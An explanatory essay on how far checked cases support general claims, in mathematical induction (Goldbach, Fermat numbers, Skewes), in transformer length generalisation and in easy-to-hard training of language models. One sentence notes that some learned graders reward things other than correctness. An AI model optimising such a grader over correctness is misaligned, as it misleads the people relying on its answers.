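Paseau, in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (2021), reports an objection from the philosophers Walsh and Waxman that scientific samples have a similar bias, because scientists generalize from observations that are all close to us in space and time. Baker, in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), answers that we know smallness affects how numbers behave, but have no reason to think that being near us affects how physical objects behave. That seems right, but it means the strength of an induction depends on what we already know about the feature the sampled cases share.

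George Pólya took a more favourable view of induction than Frege, although one of Pólya's own conjectures passed 1,500 checks and turned out to be false. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya described confirmed cases as strong evidence that encourages a mathematician to attempt a difficult proof. Baker makes a similar point. If two conjectures seem equally plausible, but a mathematician has confirmed one for the first 1,000 numbers and the other for only a handful, it is more sensible to try to prove the first. One reason is that most false conjectures fail early, so one that survives a thousand checks is more likely to be true.

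In the 2024 paper, Baker abandons the earlier conclusion and argues that the bias towards small numbers makes the evidence stronger. Small numbers are unusually varied. The first 1,000 include 31 squares and 168 primes, whereas beyond 250,000 some stretches of 1,000 consecutive numbers contain no squares. Small numbers also include the extreme cases where general claims often fail. Baker compares this to testing a proposed limit on human strength. Finding that a thousand professional athletes all fall within the limit is better evidence for it than finding the same for a thousand people picked at random.

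This defence works for claims that would fail because of a property small numbers also have. It doesn't help with the Mertens and Skewes cases, where a failure needs many waves to peak together. Baker allows for exceptions. For example, the claim that no number is the sum of two positive cubes in three different ways first fails at 87,539,319. Larger numbers have more cubes below them to combine, so small numbers are an easy test of this claim.

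### How much a million successes should change someone's mind

Suppose a mathematician thinks a claim is equally likely to be true for every whole number or to be true up to some unknown size and then false. Before checking any cases, the mathematician assigns probability t to the first failure lying beyond N if the claim is false. The first N checks are certain to succeed if the claim is always true, and all succeed with probability t if it is not. By Bayes's theorem, N successes raise the probability that the claim is always true from 1/2 to 1/(1 + t).

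The table shows the result for three mathematicians who have checked every number of up to six digits, just under a million cases. They differ only in where they expect a false claim to fail.

| Expectation if the claim is false | t | Probability that it is always true |
|---|---|---|
| Each number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing if all earlier ones hold | less than 1/10⁴³⁴ | almost exactly 100% |
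| The first failure has more than d digits with probability 1/(d + 1) | 1/7 | 87.5% |
| The first failure is equally likely to have 1, 2, 3, … or 1,000 digits | 994/1,000 | 50.15% |

The same successes can make one mathematician virtually certain and barely affect another. Checking every number of up to 18 digits would take about a trillion times as many cases, yet it would raise the 87.5% only to 95% and the 50.15% only to 50.45%. Such a slow response isn't unreasonable, because someone who knows about Skewes's problem has good reason to think in numbers of digits. The waves that determine the answer to that problem depend on log x.

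Under the formula, Baker's original position requires t = 1, because successes leave the probability at exactly 1/2 only in that case. Setting t = 1 means being certain in advance that the claim, even if false, would hold throughout the checked range. Hardly anyone could be certain of that about a new conjecture, so confirmed cases are nearly always some evidence, though perhaps very little.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow such doubts, because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows from the axioms, proved or not. Paseau therefore uses a looser version for people who cannot see all the consequences of their beliefs.

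In this version, the probability that a claim is always true is a product of infinitely many factors. Each factor is the probability that one case holds, given that all earlier cases do. If infinitely many factors were 0.999 or less, the product would be zero. So anyone who gives the general claim a probability above zero must already expect failures to become increasingly rare. In one of Paseau's examples, the factors are the cube root of ½, the ninth root of ½, the 27th root and so on, or about 0.79, 0.93 and 0.97. Their infinite product is about 0.71. After three successes, the probability that the claim is always true rises to about 0.99, and all later successes together can add only about 0.01.

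Paseau concludes that most of the value of checking comes early, which counts against the idea that larger numbers always make better evidence. But even the early checks may be more than a computer can do. A mathematician who thinks the first failure is equally likely to have any number of digits up to 1,000 will learn almost everything by the time the checks reach 1,000 digits, and no computer can check every number that far. Paseau accepts that sceptics can reply in this way, but thinks they should object that the numbers checked lack variety, not that they are small. The comparison is with a vaccine tested only on children under ten. If every age group reacts differently, testing it only on people in their thirties would be no better.

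### Adding up the chances of later failures

A model of how failures arise can replace guesses about where the first one would be. The model gives a probability of failure at each size. The sum of these probabilities over all sizes beyond the checked range is an upper limit on the probability of at least one later failure.

Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, now called a Fermat number and written F_n, is prime. The first five, F₀ to F₄, are: 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. A random number near x is prime with probability about 1/log x, again with the natural logarithm. *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (2021) applies this to Fermat numbers and gets a probability of about 1/(2^n log 2) for F_n. For F₅ this is 1 in 22. So despite five successes in a row, the sixth case was very likely to fail, and Leonhard Euler showed in 1732 that it does:

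2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417.

Fermat numbers are not random, however. For example, every prime factor of F₅ must be one more than a multiple of 128, so the only candidates up to 641 are 257 and 641 itself. This rules out most small factors and makes F₅ more likely to be prime, but each remaining candidate is also more likely than usual to divide it. Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, estimate that these effects nearly cancel, and put the probability that F_n is prime at no more than about 4/2^n. Even this more generous figure gives F₅ only a 1 in 8 chance. Mathematicians have since shown that F₅ to F₃₂ are all composite. From F₃₃ onwards, the estimates add up to

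4/2³³ + 4/2³⁴ + 4/2³⁵ + … = 1/2³⁰,

so the expected number of further Fermat primes is less than one in a billion.

The simple formula also makes the first five successes look surprising. Multiplying the five values of 1/log F_n gives a probability of only about 1 in 300 that all five Fermat numbers are prime. But people tend to notice formulas that start well, and there are many formulas to try. *Conjecture* (2024) tests some and finds that 2^(2^n) + 93 is prime for every n from 1 to 6, one more success than Fermat's five.

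### Goldbach's conjecture

In 1742, Christian Goldbach proposed a conjecture whose modern form is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Larger even numbers are less likely to be counterexamples. An even number M is the sum of two odd numbers in about M/4 ways, and an odd number of roughly that size is prime with probability about 2/log M. Both numbers in a pair are therefore prime with probability about 4/(log M)², so we would expect about M/(log M)² pairs of primes.

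For M = 100 this gives 4.7, and there are six pairs: 3 + 97, 11 + 89, 17 + 83, 29 + 71, 41 + 59 and 47 + 53. For a million it gives 5,239, and the actual number is 5,402. The numbers closest to failing are tiny ones such as 8 and 12, which have one pair each.

If the pairs were independent, the chance that no two primes add up to an even number M would be about e^(−M/(log M)²). For a million, that is about 1 in 10²²⁷⁵. *Empirical verification of the even Goldbach conjecture and computation of prime gaps* reports a check of every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. For a number that size, the chance of failure would be about e^(−2.2 × 10¹⁵), a decimal that starts with about 950 trillion zeros. The chances for larger numbers shrink so quickly that they add up to only about a thousand times that. Some numbers, such as powers of 2, have about a third fewer pairs than the formula predicts, but the total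 stays below e^(−10¹⁵), the limit given in *Violation Probability of Goldbach Conjecture and Generalization to Prime-like Distributions* (2025).

Nobody should be that confident in the conjecture, because the model may be wrong. Suppose someone forgot that nearly all primes are odd and gave every number near M the same probability of being prime, 1/log M. The model would predict about 2,600 pairs of primes for odd numbers near a million as well. But an odd number is the sum of two primes only if one of them is 2, so 11, 17, 23 and most other odd numbers have no pair.

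A model can also predict failures that never happen. A theorem that goes back to Euler shows that no cube is the sum of two smaller positive cubes, but a model that treats such sums as random numbers predicts otherwise. The number of pairs of positive numbers up to N grows like N², while the chance that a random number as large as the sum of their cubes is itself a cube falls like 1/N². The model therefore predicts about the same number of new failures each time N doubles, and infinitely many in total.

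Confirmed cases of Goldbach's conjecture are valuable partly because they test the probabilistic model. In *On the probabilistic complexity of numerically checking the binary Goldbach conjecture in certain intervals*, Deshouillers and te Riele (1998) used such a model to predict how much work a computer would need to find pairs of primes that add up to each even number. The predictions agreed reasonably well with actual runs, which covered every even number up to 10¹⁴ and blocks of numbers starting at various powers of ten up to 10³⁰⁰. These results make it less likely that the model breaks down just beyond 4 × 10¹⁸. They come from a kind of sampling of large numbers that Baker says mathematicians almost never do.

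Goldbach's conjecture is still unproven. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint of 4 December, treats it as an open conjecture. Two weaker versions are now theorems:

- Every odd number from 7 onwards is the sum of three primes. Ivan Vinogradov proved this for all sufficiently large odd numbers in the 1930s, and Harald Helfgott completed the proof in 2013. Vinogradov's result changed the role of checking, because only finitely many cases were left.
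- Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI model GPT-6 Astra proved this in September, and the proof checker Lean accepted the proof.

Philosophers still disagree about whether such strong evidence can amount to knowledge. In *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, Paseau (2023) uses Goldbach's conjecture as a case study and argues that mathematicians can know some things without proof.

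The pattern in Skewes's problem has passed even more checks than Goldbach's conjecture, so counting successes would not have distinguished them. They differ in how likely a later failure is. In Skewes's problem, the waves have roughly the same small chance of aligning in each further tenfold range of numbers. These chances add up without limit, so we should expect a failure eventually, however many cases have held. To trust a claim far beyond the checked range, we need a reason to think that size makes no difference to it, or that failures become rare quickly enough for their total chance to stay small.

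## Is a transformer's behaviour on long inputs fixed by its behaviour on short ones?

For some transformers, behaviour on short inputs does fix behaviour on long ones, at least in principle. A transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, reads a sequence of symbols and lets each position draw on earlier ones, an operation called attention. If two transformers round every number to a fixed precision and agree on all inputs up to a certain length, they also agree on all longer inputs. A program can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the transformers, but that length is far too large to check in practice. For transformers that don't round inside attention, no program can calculate a sufficient length.

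Length generalisation means behaving correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Researchers have often studied it with addition, because the rule for adding is the same at every length.

### Adding longer numbers

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained transformers of several sizes to add. They wrote each digit with its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, got 98.8% of sums of 60-digit numbers right. But when trained on numbers of up to 15 digits instead, that model and two smaller ones got no sums of 20-digit numbers right.

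More training examples didn't help. A 770-million-parameter model trained on numbers of up to 30 digits got between 20% and 50% of the 60-digit sums right, whether it had seen 100,000 examples or 10 million. In one answer it wrote the correct place markers from 10e60 down to 10e38, then skipped to 10e27 and continued to the end, leaving out ten digits.

Accuracy on longer numbers also started to fall after a while, even though accuracy within the training range always reached 100%. Someone who tested only within that range would have missed the decline. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports a similar decline when transformers are given longer contexts than they were trained on. With the usual training method, performance on these contexts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during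 training, greatly reduced the problem.

Standard transformers still struggle to add numbers longer than those they were trained on unless the input includes hints about which digits belong together, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), which trains models on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tests them on 20 to 60. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) says that generalizing to much longer inputs remains hard to achieve reliably, even with careful tuning.

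Results can be much better when a model writes out its intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) studies tasks in which a series of moves changes a state. In some of these tasks, exactly one move leads from any state to any other, as with turning the hour hand of a clock forward. Training on short series of such moves gave nearly perfect accuracy on much longer ones. When several moves could have the same effect on a state, the model could handle series longer than those it was trained on only by a constant factor. The researchers extended this range by having the model label examples twice as long, training it on its own labels, and repeating the process.

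### A small counting language

Whether a transformer can generalise to longer inputs depends heavily on the task. The best predictor so far is whether someone can write the task as a program in C-RASP, a small language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 to describe what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program can count the positions up to the current one that have some property, add and subtract such counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine these comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

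Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give an example that checks whether a string of brackets is balanced and never nests more than four deep. In words, the program is:

1. **In range:** the number of "(" so far minus the number of ")" so far is between 0 and 4.
2. **Always in range:** the number of positions so far where line 1 is false is 0.
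3. **Accept:** at the end of the string, line 2 is true and there are as many "(" as ")".

For the string "())(", the differences in line 1 are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The −1 makes line 2 false from the third position onwards, so the program rejects the string even though it has two opening and two closing brackets.

A transformer can count this way because attention can average over all positions so far. If the network marks each "(" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, the average is the share of positions that hold a "(". Comparing two such shares for the same string gives the same result as comparing the two counts. Line 2 counts positions using the result of another count, so the program has two levels of counting, which correspond to two transformer layers.

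*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that C-RASP predicted length generalisation much better than older measures of task complexity. One older measure is dot-depth, and transformers succeeded at a task of dot-depth 12 but failed at one of dot-depth 2. They also fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of a's. No C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length.

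### How long do the training strings have to be?

C-RASP indicates which tasks a transformer can learn from sufficiently long strings, but not how long is sufficient. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, define a quantity that answers this. Call anything that gives a yes-or-no answer for every string a hypothesis. It might be a program or a transformer, and it has a size, such as the length of the program. The length complexity N(c) is the smallest number n with this property:

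any two different hypotheses of size at most c give different answers on some string of length at most n.

Finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states, are a simple example. One two-state automaton accepts only the empty string, and another accepts every string of even length. They agree on strings of length 0 and 1 but disagree at length 2. Chen and colleagues show that if two automata with at most c states disagree on any string, they disagree on one of length at most 2c − 2. For ten states the bound is 18, so with a two-letter alphabet there are 524,287 strings to check.

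Suppose a learner sees the right answer for every string up to length N(c) and chooses the smallest hypothesis that fits. If the true rule has size at most c, so does the chosen hypothesis. The two agree on every string up to length N(c), so they must be the same. With only shorter strings, no learner can be sure of success, because two different hypotheses of size at most c would fit the same data and the true rule could be the one it didn't choose.

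The limit on size is essential, just as a limit on the degree was for proving a formula from five checks. Without a limit on size, for any length we check up to, some larger hypothesis gives the same answers up to that length but differs on a single longer string.

A program can calculate an upper bound on N(c) exactly when a program can decide whether two hypotheses are equivalent, meaning that they agree on every string. Chen and colleagues prove both directions:

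- Suppose we can calculate a bound. As with cutoffs, a finite check then settles the question: take the larger of the two sizes as c and compare the hypotheses on every string up to the bound.
- Suppose we can decide equivalence. List all the hypotheses of size at most c, of which there are finitely many. For each pair that is not equivalent, try longer and longer strings until the two disagree. The search must end because we already know that they disagree somewhere. The longest string needed for any pair gives N(c).

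No program can always decide whether two context-free grammars, which describe nested structures such as the syntax of programming languages, are equivalent. So although N(c) exists for every c, no program can calculate a bound on it. The same is true of the cutoffs for some concurrent systems.

For C-RASP programs with one level of counting, Chen and colleagues found a bound that grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. They also found a bound for a restricted version with two levels. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives bounds for certain transformers with one or two layers.

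### No computable bound from two layers on

Yang and colleagues proved in March 2026 that no algorithm can calculate a bound for C-RASP in general, even with only two levels of counting. An algorithm that decides whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent could also decide whether a program accepts any string, by comparing it with one that always rejects. Yang and colleagues show that an algorithm for deciding whether a program accepts any string would also solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

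That problem concerns Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number unknowns, such as x² = 61y² + 1. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

Yang and colleagues turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string if and only if the string encodes a solution. They first break the equation into simple ones of the form x = 5, x + y = z or x × y = z, adding variables where necessary. Each variable's value is the number of times its letter occurs in the string. C-RASP can check addition directly by testing whether the count of x plus the count of y equals the count of z.

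C-RASP cannot multiply two counts, but it can check that blocks of letters have equal length. The string for 3 × 2 = 6 is

xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's. At each y, the program checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's equals the number of x's. At each Y, it checks that there have been as many Z's as z's. Every block of z's must then be as long as the block of x's, and there is one block of z's for each y. A few more comparisons ensure that the letters come in the right order. The full program joins the strings for all the simple equations and checks that each variable has the same count wherever it occurs.

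The equation x² = 61y² + 1 shows how long such strings can be. If we require y to be at least 1, which rules out the trivial solution x = 1, y = 0, the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The program for this equation with that requirement is short, but it accepts no string with fewer than 3 × 10¹⁸ letters, so on shorter strings it gives the same answers as a program that always rejects.

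The theorem also applies to transformers with two or more layers if they round numbers everywhere except inside attention, because these compute exactly what C-RASP can express. The theorem doesn't contradict the earlier bound for two levels, since Chen and colleagues excluded constants like the 4 in the bracket program, and Yang and colleagues prove that the program requires such constants.

### An exponential bound at fixed precision

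Real computers round numbers inside attention too. As a string grows, a single position's share of the attention eventually rounds to zero, so a transformer with fixed precision can count only up to some limit. Yang and colleagues describe these transformers with a version of C-RASP that can add counts but not subtract them. A program in this version can check whether a string contains at least 1,000 a's, but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

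For this version, the length complexity has a computable bound that grows exponentially with the size of the program. Yang and colleagues also prove that exponential growth is unavoidable. The constant in the program "exactly 1,000,000 a's" takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the program accepts no string shorter than a million letters. Each extra digit roughly doubles that minimum length.

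The proof of the upper bound starts with a single program that accepts exactly the strings on which two given programs disagree. This program is then translated into a formula in a temporal logic that can refer to earlier positions but cannot count. "At least three a's", for example, becomes "an a, with an a before it, and another a before that". The formula can be exponentially longer than the program. But if a formula in this logic accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the formula's length. Two programs that disagree at all must therefore disagree on some string of at most exponential length.

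### A loop-free automaton

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) show in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* that if two fixed-precision transformers agree on every string of up to C letters, they agree on every string. They calculate C from the precision, the size of the alphabet, and the number and width of the layers.

The proof uses an automaton that, with each letter, either stays in its current state or moves to one it has not been in before. Such an automaton can describe a fixed-precision transformer because later letters can add to attention's record of what has occurred in the string but cannot erase any of it.

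Henry and colleagues build one such automaton for a pair of transformers, with a final state that it reaches when the two have given different outputs. If a very long string leads to this state, deleting every letter that left the automaton's state unchanged gives a shorter string that passes through the same states and leads to the same disagreement. The shorter string has one letter for each move to a new state, so it is no longer than the longest chain of such moves, which has length at most C.

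For example, suppose one transformer outputs 1 from the fifteenth a onwards and the other always outputs 0. The automaton for this pair counts the a's from 0 to 15. Any string on which the two disagree, however long, can be shortened to fifteen a's.

A trained model is unlikely to be right on every string up to length C, so Henry and colleagues also prove a version that allows errors. It applies to random strings, in which every letter is equally likely. If two transformers disagree on at most a fraction ε of strings up to a sufficient length K, they disagree on less than 3ε of strings up to any greater length. For a two-letter alphabet, C = 15 and ε = 1%, the formula gives K = 65.

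This works because a random string of 65 letters has probably taken the automaton to a state it will never leave. At least half of all strings of up to 65 letters have exactly 65, so an overall error rate of 1% means an error rate of at most 2% at that length. The chance that the automaton can still change state adds at most another 1%. The guarantee covers only random strings, so someone who chooses long inputs deliberately could pick them all from the 3% on which the transformers may disagree.

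### Longer strings or more of them

In practice, a model trains on a sample of strings instead of all of them. Henry and colleagues therefore ask how many it needs. For a two-letter alphabet and N random training strings of up to K letters, they prove with high probability that

error rate on longer strings ≤ 2B / (N × a(K)).

Here B depends on the sizes of the transformers, their precision and the required confidence. The term a(K) is the probability of at least C heads in K tosses of a fair coin. It appears because, until the automaton settles, at least one of the two letters always moves it forward.

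Suppose C is 15, and that with extremely long training strings, 10,000 of them would be enough for the error rate we want. The formula then gives these numbers:

| Maximum training length K | a(K) | Strings sufficient | Letters in total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | no guarantee | – |
| 15 | 0.003% | 328 million | 4.9 billion |
| 20 | 2.1% | 483,000 | 9.7 million |
| 30 | 57.2% | 17,500 | 524,000 |
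| 40 | 96.0% | 10,400 | 417,000 |
| 60 | almost 100% | 10,000 | 600,000 |

Doubling the string length from 15 to 30 letters cuts the sufficient number of strings by a factor of nearly 19,000, because far more of the longer strings are informative. For example, one transformer outputs 0 until it has read fifteen a's, and another always outputs 0. Only one in 32,768 strings of 15 letters distinguishes the two, compared with more than half of the strings of 30 letters. Beyond about 40 letters, extra length helps little because nearly every string already distinguishes them.

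Henry and colleagues compared these predictions with transformers they trained in the ordinary way. One task was to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had occurred. They tested the models on strings five times as long as the training strings, and kept only models that made no errors on the training data. As predicted, more complex tasks required longer strings and more of them, and longer strings could replace a much larger number of short ones. The size of the trained model mattered less than the theory suggests.

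### Compressing the strings

An exponential bound on length gives a doubly exponential bound on the number of strings, because the number of strings up to a given length grows exponentially with that length. A learner that needs every string of up to 1,000 letters from a two-letter alphabet needs more than 10³⁰¹ strings.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a learner needs far fewer strings. The paper writes strings in a compressed form that replaces repeats with a count, so a thousand a's become "a, 1,000 times". With the count in binary and a few separating marks, this takes 14 characters, and there are fewer than 10¹² compressed strings of up to that length. The paper proves that if two programs in the restricted version of C-RASP differ on any string, they differ on one whose compressed length is at most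 polynomial in the size of the programs. The learner therefore needs only the strings that compress well. Some of these are still exponentially long when uncompressed, and the transformer has to read them in full.

The result may explain why transformers fail to generalise on a limited version of parity, which accepts strings with an even number of a's up to some maximum. C-RASP can express this version, though not parity itself, so transformers should generalise on it. Yet in experiments they fail even with a maximum of 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the program has to list every permitted number (0, 2, 4 and so on). Its size therefore grows in proportion to the maximum, and the number of training strings that suffices can grow exponentially. A program that checks for more than 50 a's needs only one constant, and transformers generalise well on tasks of this kind. But the theorem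 gives only an upper limit on the number of strings needed, so it doesn't prove that limited parity requires that many.

### Applying the bounds to trained models

The theorems assume learners that work differently from real training. Chen and colleagues' learner searches for the smallest hypothesis that fits, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for finite automata. One of Henry and colleagues' learners repeatedly sets all of a network's parameters at random until the network fits the training data. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters step by step and may arrive at a different solution.

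The agreement theorem holds for any two fixed-precision transformers of the kind that Henry and colleagues define, however they were trained. These transformers lack the position information that most language models use. We can draw conclusions about a task from the theorem only if some transformer of this kind performs the task correctly at every length. None does this for parity, so one that gets parity right on every string of up to 1,000 letters must fail on some longer string.

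The value of C is also far beyond any practical length. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for it and take the smaller result. The first formula raises the number of possible values of a stored number to a power that depends on the network's width. With 16-bit numbers and a typical width of 64 for each part of the attention mechanism, this alone is more than 10³¹². The second grows with the number of layers and the size of the alphabet, which for a language model is the number of different tokens (words or parts of words) it can read. For 32 layers and 50,000 tokens, it gives at least 10¹¹⁵.

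A better proof might reduce these numbers, but they would still depend on precision. Henry and colleagues construct two-layer transformers that agree on every string of up to k + 1 letters and disagree on every longer one. The transformers' arithmetic can represent about 4k different values, and one of the transformers changes its output when a sum inside attention exceeds the largest of them. Integer overflow caused the binary search fault in much the same way.

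These bounds cover the worst case, and transformers often generalise well beyond their training lengths even when those lengths fall short of the bounds. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models generalised from length 50 to 150, or even from 40 to 500, before getting worse on longer strings. Those models were large enough to represent a correct solution for every length but had not learned it. The theorems do not predict the length at which such a model will start to fail.

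## Do models trained on easy problems solve and grade hard ones?

Training a language model on easy problems often improves its answers to hard ones, sometimes almost as much as training on hard problems would. The benefit usually shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows, and in some experiments it disappears. Models that have learned to grade solutions to easy problems can also help pick out correct solutions to harder ones, although some reward things other than correctness.

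The results also depend on how researchers measure difficulty, because a question that people find hard may be easy for a model.

### From third-grade science to college questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after giving them easy questions with answers, hard questions with answers, or neither. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the simplest version, the prompt had eight or ten questions with answers before each test question. In other versions, they trained the model on 160 questions with answers.

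The questions came from four collections: grade-school science, high-school and college science and mathematics, general-knowledge trivia, and arithmetic word problems. The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, though not every collection had the information for all of them:

- the school grade at which people learn to answer the question
- an expert's rating
- the kind of thinking required, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
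- the number of words in the question
- the number of characters in the answer
- the number of reasoning steps
- how badly smaller models do on the question after training on similar ones

To compare easy and hard training, Hase and colleagues calculated the share of the supervision gap recovered:

share recovered = (E − U) / (H − U)

Here E, H and U are all accuracies on hard questions. E is the model's accuracy after training on easy questions, H is its accuracy after training on hard ones, and U is its accuracy without training. For example, if the model gets 50% of the hard questions right without training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, then easy training gains 8 points and hard training gains 10, so the share is 80%.

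The share was usually between 70% and 100%, and it was close to 100% when the model learned from high-school questions and answered college ones. A model can have a high share and still get many questions wrong. In the example above, it gets 42% of the hard questions wrong, and training on hard questions would have helped only slightly more.

The share fell when the difference in difficulty was larger. Training on eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%. Part of the drop from nearly 100% to 74% may come from a change of subject, since the college questions included mathematics and computer science. But the third-grade and eighth-grade questions came from the same collection, so difficulty is a more likely reason for the drop from 74% to 57%.

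Training on easy questions can even work better than training on hard ones if people make more mistakes when they label the hard ones. Hase and colleagues tested this by deliberately corrupting some of the answers. When 10% of the easy answers and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on college questions. Such error rates are realistic for specialised subjects. They cite a study in which people who had a PhD or were working towards one got up to 40% of some physics problems wrong.

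### Difficulty for people and for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less favourable conclusion after measuring difficulty by which questions models get wrong. They gathered published results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six collections of questions. They then estimated difficulty with a formula that Georg Rasch published in 1960 and that test designers use to analyse exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The probability that the model answers the question correctly is

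P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The chance that a model answers a question correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, β. A model with ability 1 has a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1, 73% at difficulty 0, and 12% at difficulty 3. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

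The Rasch model assumes that the same questions are hard for all models. If every model has answered every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as a simple count of the models that got each one wrong. Kordi and colleagues also tried more elaborate formulas, but these gave strange results. One put questions that no model had answered correctly near the middle of the scale. The simple ranking also worked for two newer models that weren't used to produce it. Their accuracy fell from the easiest questions to the hardest.

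This ranking matched human measures of difficulty poorly. Kordi and colleagues compared them using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest values were 0.56, for answer length in competition mathematics, and 0.49, for the number of steps in arithmetic word problems. But the number of steps in competition mathematics had a correlation of −0.08. The competition problems all came from Level 5, the hardest level of the MATH collection, and this narrow range probably weakens the correlation.

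Some questions show how large the disagreement can be. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth for models, and two models with at least 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A college question about classifying an enzyme falls in the easiest tenth. The large models very likely knew enough to answer the question about the ball, so the way the test scored their answers may be partly to blame. Kordi and colleagues looked for wrong answer keys among the hardest questions but found few, including five in the hardest tenth of the arithmetic problems.

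They then sorted each collection into ten equal groups by difficulty. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time, and compared each model's accuracy on the other nine groups before and after training.

Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of expert-level multiple-choice questions, the largest model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the groups closest in difficulty, but the benefit quickly faded in the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, accuracy could fall below its level before training. Training on the hardest reasoning puzzles also made models worse at easy ones. Gains varied between collections, and grade-school science showed almost none from any group. Arithmetic problems showed moderate gains for the Qwen models, but not for most groups with the Llama models.

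### Reinforcement learning on one level at a time

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that reached the right answer. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems from one difficulty level at a time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted the problems into five levels, from applying a single formula (Level 1) to reasoning from axioms (Level 5).

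Chen and colleagues tested the models on two sets of Level 5 problems. The steps between the accuracies suggest that the first set had about 200 problems and the second had 40. The models trained on Level 5 were trained on the first set, so their results on it (marked with an asterisk) don't measure generalisation.

| Training | 3B model, first set | 7B model, first set | 3B model, second set | 7B model, second set |
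|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 52.0% | 22.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 1 | 41.0% | 52.0% | 32.5% | 50.0% |
| Level 2 | 42.5% | 54.0% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Level 3 | 40.0% | 56.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Level 4 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| Level 5 | 46.5%* | 64.0%* | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on easier levels fail to generalise to harder ones. Most of the table supports this conclusion for Level 1. Training on Level 1 didn't help the larger model on either set, and training on none of the first four levels helped the smaller model on the first set.

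The smaller model's results differ on the second set. Level 1 training recovered 10 of the 25 points that Level 5 training gained, or 40% by the formula of Hase and colleagues, and Level 3 training recovered 90%. But with only 40 problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 7 or 8 points. Chen and colleagues also used results on this test to decide when in training to save each model, which makes the accuracies higher than they would be on new problems. Overall, the results suggest that training on the easiest level helps little with the hardest, while training on the middle levels sometimes helps.

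### Grading solutions to harder problems

Researchers train a grader instead of a solver in the hope that recognising a good solution is easier than producing one. Sun and colleagues tested this with the reward models mentioned earlier, which learned from Levels 1 to 3 of MATH and scored solutions at all levels. Their best graders scored each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

One example problem from the paper shows why the ability to grade steps might carry over to harder problems. In it, y varies inversely as √x, y is 15 when x is 24, and the task is to find x when y is 3. One model started correctly from 15 = k/√24 but then set k to 15√24/24 instead of 15√24, and got 6.25 instead of 600. Spotting this mistake only requires knowing how to rearrange a fraction, and the same mistake could occur in a much harder problem.

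Sun and colleagues first used the graders to choose between solutions. A solver generated many solutions to each problem, and the grader scored each one. The researchers then added up the scores of solutions with the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and two give 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7. A majority vote would choose 12, but this method chooses 15 because its total is 1.6, compared with 0.6 for 12.

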